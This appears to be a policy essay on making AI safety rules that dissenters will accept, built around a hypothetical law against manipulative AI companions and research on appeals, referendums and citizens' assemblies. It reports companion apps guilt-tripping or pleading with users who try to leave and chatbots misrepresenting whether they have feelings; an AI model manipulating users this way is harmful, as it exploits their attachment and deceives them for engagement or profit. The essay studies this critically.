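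If companies followed the policy, the public would be less likely to demand rights for machines that feel nothing, or to neglect machines that do feel. New York's law already has a similar rule for minors, which bars chatbots from claiming to have feelings when talking to them. Ohio's bill declares that AI systems are not sentient, but would still let a company sell a companion chatbot that claims to be heartbroken.

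The main difficulty is that designers must know a system's moral status before they can match people's reactions to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem and advises designers who are unsure of a system's status to avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer feelings from humanlike behaviour. Schwitzgebel also proposes not building systems whose status is unclear, but developers may not be able to tell when they are building one.

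Caution of that kind is sensible if the system feels nothing, but it would hide any feelings the system does have. Companies also have reasons to mislead people in either direction. A companion app earns more when users think it loves them, and a developer avoids awkward questions when its model denies having feelings. Future polls on AI consciousness will partly reflect these design choices. If every chatbot denied having an inner life, most voters might support Ohio's declaration even if it were false.

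## How can safety rules be designed so that people who disagree still comply?

If companies can change what people believe about AI by changing how a chatbot talks, legislators have some reason not to defer to those beliefs. But legislators who ignore public opinion may pass rules that hardly anyone follows. Before they draft a rule, they have to decide how much to accommodate views they think are mistaken.

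### Should rule-makers give way?

The democratic argument for giving way to public opinion is that people who live under a law should help shape it, and that officials make mistakes too. Users often know things that officials don't. For example, a regulator who has never used an AI companion may not realise what a bullied student like Ruirui gets from one. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current approaches to governing AI often differ from what citizens want. Since most of the people they surveyed wanted more attention to safety, following the public would usually mean stricter rules.

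On companions, the general public and the users may want opposite things, and a legislator can't defer to both.

Edmund Burke argued against deferring to public opinion in 1774, when he told voters in Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Public opinion about AI is often a poor guide. Support for SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, ranged from 28% to 62% depending on how pollsters described it, and companies can pay to spread whichever description suits them.

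Majorities can also be unjust. In 1958, the school board of Little Rock, Arkansas, asked to put off desegregation for two and a half years because of public hostility. The US Supreme Court refused, because local hostility was no reason to deny Black children their rights.

A middle view is that public opinion affects what will work but doesn't settle what is right. Suppose a legislator thinks a ban on AI companions would be justified, but learns that two-thirds of users would move to a foreign app with no safeguards. She may choose a narrower rule because it would protect more people, even though her view of the harm hasn't changed.

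This view is the most convincing of the three, but if legislators weaken a rule whenever people threaten to ignore it, people have a reason to make threats. Legislators should therefore change a rule in response to resistance when the change would protect people better, not just to end an argument.

### A badly drafted law

Suppose a state wants to protect adults from emotionally manipulative AI companions. The concern is reasonable. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the time, the apps replied manipulatively, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty. In the researchers' experiments, these replies kept people talking mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

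Under the first draft of this invented law, nobody may "provide or use a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence". It takes effect in 14 days, with fines of $500 for users and $50,000 for companies. The legislature publishes no reasons, and the law provides no appeal and no date for review. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening would have two weeks to stop or risk a $500 fine.

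### Who must obey, and what they must stop doing

The redraft first deletes "or use", so that only companies, whose products the state can test, have duties and users have no rule to break. This approach depends on how well companies carry out those duties, as Australia's social media ban showed. It also doesn't cover an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

The redraft then replaces "encourages emotional dependence" with a short list of banned behaviours. A companion may not plead, act hurt or threaten to harm itself when a user tries to leave. It also may not claim to suffer while the user is away, or use the user's attachment to sell them something. It can still flirt, comfort the user and remember their birthday. Many users who would resent losing their companions would probably agree that a company shouldn't make them feel guilty for ending a conversation, so *M*, their moral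 agreement with the rule, should be higher.

A narrow definition also reduces over-compliance. Suppose an AI companion's memory feature earns a company $2 million a year. If the law is so vague that the company sees a 10% chance of an order costing it $50 million, the expected cost of keeping the feature is $5 million, so the company removes it. If a clear list cuts the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $0.5 million and users keep the feature.

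However, companies can get round a list by using tactics it doesn't include. An AI companion might politely let a user leave, then send her a sad message an hour later. The redraft therefore lets the regulator add tactics to the list, but companies face fines only for using a tactic after it has been added.

### How users find out

The redraft gives companies six months to prepare. They must give users 60 days' notice before changing an existing companion and provide a button that exports every conversation. Users would then not have to copy their conversations in a hurry, as they did after China's short notice. But the evidence that notice reduces anger is weak, since protests over GPT-4o peaked around the removal that OpenAI had announced in advance. Notice also prolongs the harm and gives opponents time to lobby. An export button makes it easier to rebuild a companion on an open-weight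 model, but without the button, people could lose years of conversations.

Companies must also tell users which law required the change, and link to the legislature's reasons. Esaiasson, a Swedish political scientist, used a survey experiment and a case study to compare ways politicians can respond to the public. Listening to people and explaining the decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. But people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that politicians had listened.

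An opponent of the law may be a better messenger than the regulator. *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, the supplement to another experiment, covers 1,394 people who disliked a decision. They rated it 0.2 to 0.3 points fairer when they also saw a message from a politician on the losing side. Ratings rose most when the politician accepted defeat graciously, but they rose somewhat even when the politician lamented the result. The size of the majority made no difference. A users' group that fought the companion law and then advised its members to give it a chance might help more than a press release from the regulator.

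Publishing reasons also has a drawback, because weak reasons give people grounds to object. The legislature could cite De Freitas's findings on goodbyes, but it would have trouble showing that affectionate companions harm most adults, which is another argument for the narrower law.

### A way to appeal

Under the redraft, a user can ask a state panel whether the law required the change to her companion, and the panel has 30 days to publish an answer. The panel can't make a company restore a feature, but the company can no longer blame the law for removing one that the law allows.

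Experiments on appeals and human oversight have had mixed results. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes a study of dividing things among a group, in which people thought the outcome was fairer when they could correct or appeal the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites another study in which being able to contest a decision made it seem fairer to people, but human oversight did not.

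In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment testing several kinds of appeal against a social media platform's decisions. The kind of appeal made no difference to how fair people thought the decisions were. But *AppealMod* (2023) points out that the appeals in that experiment were hypothetical and could not change the result. People may value an appeal only if they have some chance of winning.

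Appeals can work worse in practice than in hypothetical scenarios. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* found serious loopholes in the automated appeals available to people who had lost posts or accounts. A state that can't afford to answer appeals properly would probably do better not to promise them.

It also matters who hears the appeal. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them. People saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of fellow users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The redraft therefore puts experts on the panel, though this is unlikely to win over many users who lose their appeals.

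### Substitutes, gradual steps and review

The redraft keeps companions legal, and the regulator publishes a list of apps that have passed its tests. A lawful substitute reduces *B*, because a user who breaks the rule gains only the difference in value between the forbidden product and the permitted one. The user in the opening example gained 20 from breaking the rule. If a lawful companion is worth 16 to her, she gains only 4 by using a forbidden one instead, and may decide to comply.

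Television provides good evidence that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they have a legal substitute for what it bans. Brett Danaher and colleagues (2010) found that after the American network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, piracy of those programmes rose by about 11% compared with other networks' programmes. Many of the viewers who turned to piracy had presumably been willing to pay until the legal option disappeared. However, a substitute may preserve some of the harm, since an AI companion that never manipulates anyone can still take up five hours of someone's day.

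A regulator can phase in a rule by publishing test results and issuing warnings in the first year, then starting fines in the second. Kahan's argument for mild penalties and Acemoglu and Jackson's model both support this gradual approach. However, a slow start can let opponents avoid a rule. In 1955, the US Supreme Court told Southern schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", but in 1964 only about 2% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. A gradual rule therefore needs a timetable that its opponents can't extend.

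Finally, the redraft requires an independent review after two years and a vote in the legislature on the findings. The review gives people who lost the argument a reason to collect evidence and try again, as Stockholm's trial did for opponents of the congestion charge. The redraft specifies in advance what the review will measure, including how many users moved to untested apps and how many still find it hard to end a conversation.

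The law has no expiry date, because one would let opponents end the law by blocking a vote to renew it. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years because Congress didn't renew it, although polls found that most people wanted to keep it.

The table gives the likely effects of each change. They are predictions, since nobody has tested such a law.

| Change | Evasion | Displacement | Political support |
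|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only on companies | Users have no rule to evade; companies may hide tactics | Little change | Rises, because no user faces a fine |
| A short list of banned tactics | Companies look for unlisted tactics | Falls, because users keep most features | Rises among users; some campaigners may find the law too weak |
| Notice and an export button | Little change | May rise, because companions are easier to rebuild elsewhere | Less anger, but more time for lobbying |
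| Published reasons | May fall slightly | Little change | Rises if the reasons are good |
| Appeals | Little change | Falls if companies restore features | Rises if some appeals succeed |
| Lawful, tested companions | Little change | Falls most | Rises among users |
| Warnings before fines | Some companies delay | May fall, because companies have less reason to withdraw products suddenly | Rises among companies |
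| Review after two years | Some companies wait for repeal | Little change | Opponents may accept the law for now, but could win repeal |

### Does taking part make losers accept a decision?

The state could also change who decides by opening a consultation, convening a citizens' assembly (a randomly chosen group that hears from experts, discusses an issue and makes a recommendation) or holding a referendum.

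*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments in Sweden. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 1,001 randomly selected adults to imagine that their municipality had decided whether to ban begging. Some read that local politicians had made the decision, and others read that citizens had made it in a referendum.

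People thought the referendum was fairer, but it raised their acceptance of the decision by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant. Getting the outcome they wanted raised acceptance by 0.416. People who got their way also judged the procedure fairer, so part of the link that surveys find between perceived fairness and acceptance comes from whether people got the outcome they wanted.

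Some of the experiments involved real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each, to be either donated to Doctors Without Borders or spent on a party. When experts made the choice, letting pupils discuss it first had no significant effect on acceptance. In another experiment, pupils voted, and in some classes the researchers then helped the losing side by forcing a second vote. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes. Obvious bias therefore seems to reduce acceptance more than an extra discussion raises it.

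Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, got more encouraging results in Ireland. They asked 1,309 adults whether they supported a universal basic income, then told each that the decision had gone against their view. A referendum raised acceptance by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a decision by parliament. A citizens' assembly raised it by 0.22 if the final decision followed its recommendation, but had no significant effect if politicians or voters overruled it.

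In that experiment, whenever politicians followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had disagreed with the respondent. So people may have accepted the decision partly because ordinary citizens had studied the issue and disagreed with them, and not only because politicians had followed the assembly's advice. Acceptance rose mainly among people with little trust in politicians, who are probably the people a regulator most needs to reach.

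It is unclear why the Irish and Swedish results differ. The Swedish figure includes winners, who may not care how they won. Irish voters are also used to referendums.

Other studies mostly find that taking part in a decision makes people see it as fairer, though they may still not accept it. In all 12 of the experiments that Werner and Marien ran in the Netherlands and Sweden for *Process vs. Outcome?* (2020), people rated participatory decisions as fairer, even when they disliked the result. Vittori (2024) found that under some procedures, Italians who didn't get the outcome they wanted were as satisfied as some groups who did.

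However, an assembly may not be worth its extra cost. *The right kind of participation?* (2019) found that people saw a process with an assembly as more legitimate than one without public involvement, but no more legitimate than one with another form of participation.

People who sit in an assembly may react differently from people who only read about it. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a study of a June 2023 assembly of about 100 people, where members on the losing side accepted the result. But those members had taken part in the discussions, which almost nobody affected by a law can do.

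In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to give more people that experience. In a trial with 181 Americans, some spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some explored a display where they could hear other participants explain their positions. Everyone then learned that the decisions had gone against them.

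The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and willingness to comply by 0.34, although the second result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The interview made people feel heard but otherwise did little to improve their view of the process. It also seemed to weaken the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took defeat harder. A regulator who collects comments should therefore show people what others wrote.

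These studies measured what people said about a decision or how it was made, and none seems to have tested whether they later complied. The studies also didn't take away anything like a companion.

In March 2018, the Netherlands held an advisory referendum on its Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. About 49% voted against the law and 47% for it. Because the result wasn't binding, the government could keep the law, but it promised stricter limits on surveillance. Werner (2021) surveyed people before and after the vote and found that support for referendums among people with populist attitudes depended less than expected on hopes of winning, so some people apparently want a vote even when they may lose.

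A referendum would be a poor way to decide the companion law. Only about 2.4% of American internet users use AI for romantic chat, so almost all voters would be deciding for other people. A random assembly of 100 people would include two or three romantic users on average, with roughly a 9% chance of including none (0.976^100). The state could reserve seats for users, but Germann, based on another experiment with 1,308 people, warns against even minor biases in an assembly's membership. It would be safer to choose members randomly and have users give evidence. The legislature should also say beforehand how it will respond, because holding an assembly may not increase acceptance if the legislature then overrules it.

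### Proposals made for AI

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people may reject a safe and useful AI system if they don't accept its makers' right to set its rules. Social media companies made it far easier to publish and organise, but many people still objected to a few firms controlling public debate.

Abiri proposes three principles. Integration means that institutions people already recognise as lawmakers, such as legislatures and agencies, should make the important rules. Familiarity means publishing rules and the reasons for them in forms people know, with plain language, stable terms and a record of every change. Contestation means that people can appeal to someone impartial who can correct mistakes and must decide by a deadline.

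Abiri's most ambitious idea is "public constitutional AI". Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri proposes that the public adopt such a document through its own institutions, and auditors could then check models against it. For the companion law, an assembly could help write the list of forbidden tactics, companies could include it in their models' instructions, and the regulator could test whether the models followed it.

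Researchers have tested only parts of this programme. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which putting a policy into legal form made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form. The finding about legal form supports publishing clear, stable rules, but it also shows that legal form can make a bad policy more acceptable.

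The Irish results give some support to integration, because who made the decision affected acceptance. But in the Swedish experiments, it rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians decided. Abiri is more concerned with the choice between companies and public institutions, which those experiments didn't include. The evidence on contestation is mixed, and nobody seems to have tested whether plain rulebooks, records of changes or a public constitution make people more likely to comply with an AI rule.

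### When there is no time or the reasons are secret

Regulators can't always publish the evidence behind a safety rule. If a regulator restricts a model because the model can use a security flaw to break into hospital computers, publishing the details would help attackers. The regulator can announce the type of danger, let independent experts with security clearance examine the evidence, and publish the rest once hospitals have fixed the flaw. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer sees the secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the person she represents. Independent review is better than no check, but the public has to trust experts it can't question.

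Some dangers leave no time for consultation. American agencies can sometimes issue a rule immediately and invite comments afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies never responded to the comments on about a third of 77 major rules issued this way. An emergency AI order should therefore end after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the regulator has held a hearing and answered the main objections.

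Tightening rules gradually fails when the harm is irreversible. A regulator can tell a company to change its AI companion next year, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Any limit on releasing the weights of a dangerous model has to be strict from the start, even if the companies affected think it excessive.

### Which rules should stand without acceptance?

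Legislators have a strong reason to keep an unpopular rule if it prevents severe harm to people who never agreed to the risk, especially if the harm is irreversible. Rules that require testing whether AI models can assist with biological weapons, or protecting frontier models from theft, meet that standard. So do rules that protect a minority from the majority. The case for keeping a rule that protects adults only from their own choices is much weaker. If most of the people it is meant to protect still reject it after giving it a fair chance, legislators should usually repeal it.

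The ban on manipulative goodbyes falls somewhere in between. It protects users from something a company does to them, often without their noticing, so it could reasonably stay in place even if some users say they don't mind. That argument would not support a ban on affectionate companions.

When people neither agree with a rule nor feel bound by it, the authority has to rely on deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 200 by skipping a safety test and that its managers' resentment of the rule adds 100 to the incentive to skip it. The expected penalty then has to exceed 300. If the regulator detects only 10% of skipped tests, the fine must be above 3,000. If inspectors inside the company raise detection to 50%, a fine of just over 600 is enough. Protecting and rewarding employees who report violations would also help.

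Stronger enforcement desegregated Southern schools even though many white parents still objected. After 1964, the federal government could withhold money from districts that refused to desegregate, and courts later demanded plans that worked immediately. By 1972, about nine in ten Black children in the South attended school with white children. However, some white parents avoided desegregation by moving their children to private schools.

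Enforcement on that scale also has to continue after the next election. A fee on frontier developers could pay for inspectors more reliably than an annual budget that lobbyists can campaign to cut, though the regulator would then depend on the industry for its income.

The companion law doesn't justify that much enforcement. If a man runs an open-weight companion at home and tells it to beg him to stay, the state should leave him alone, because no company is manipulating him and the state could catch him only by searching his computer.
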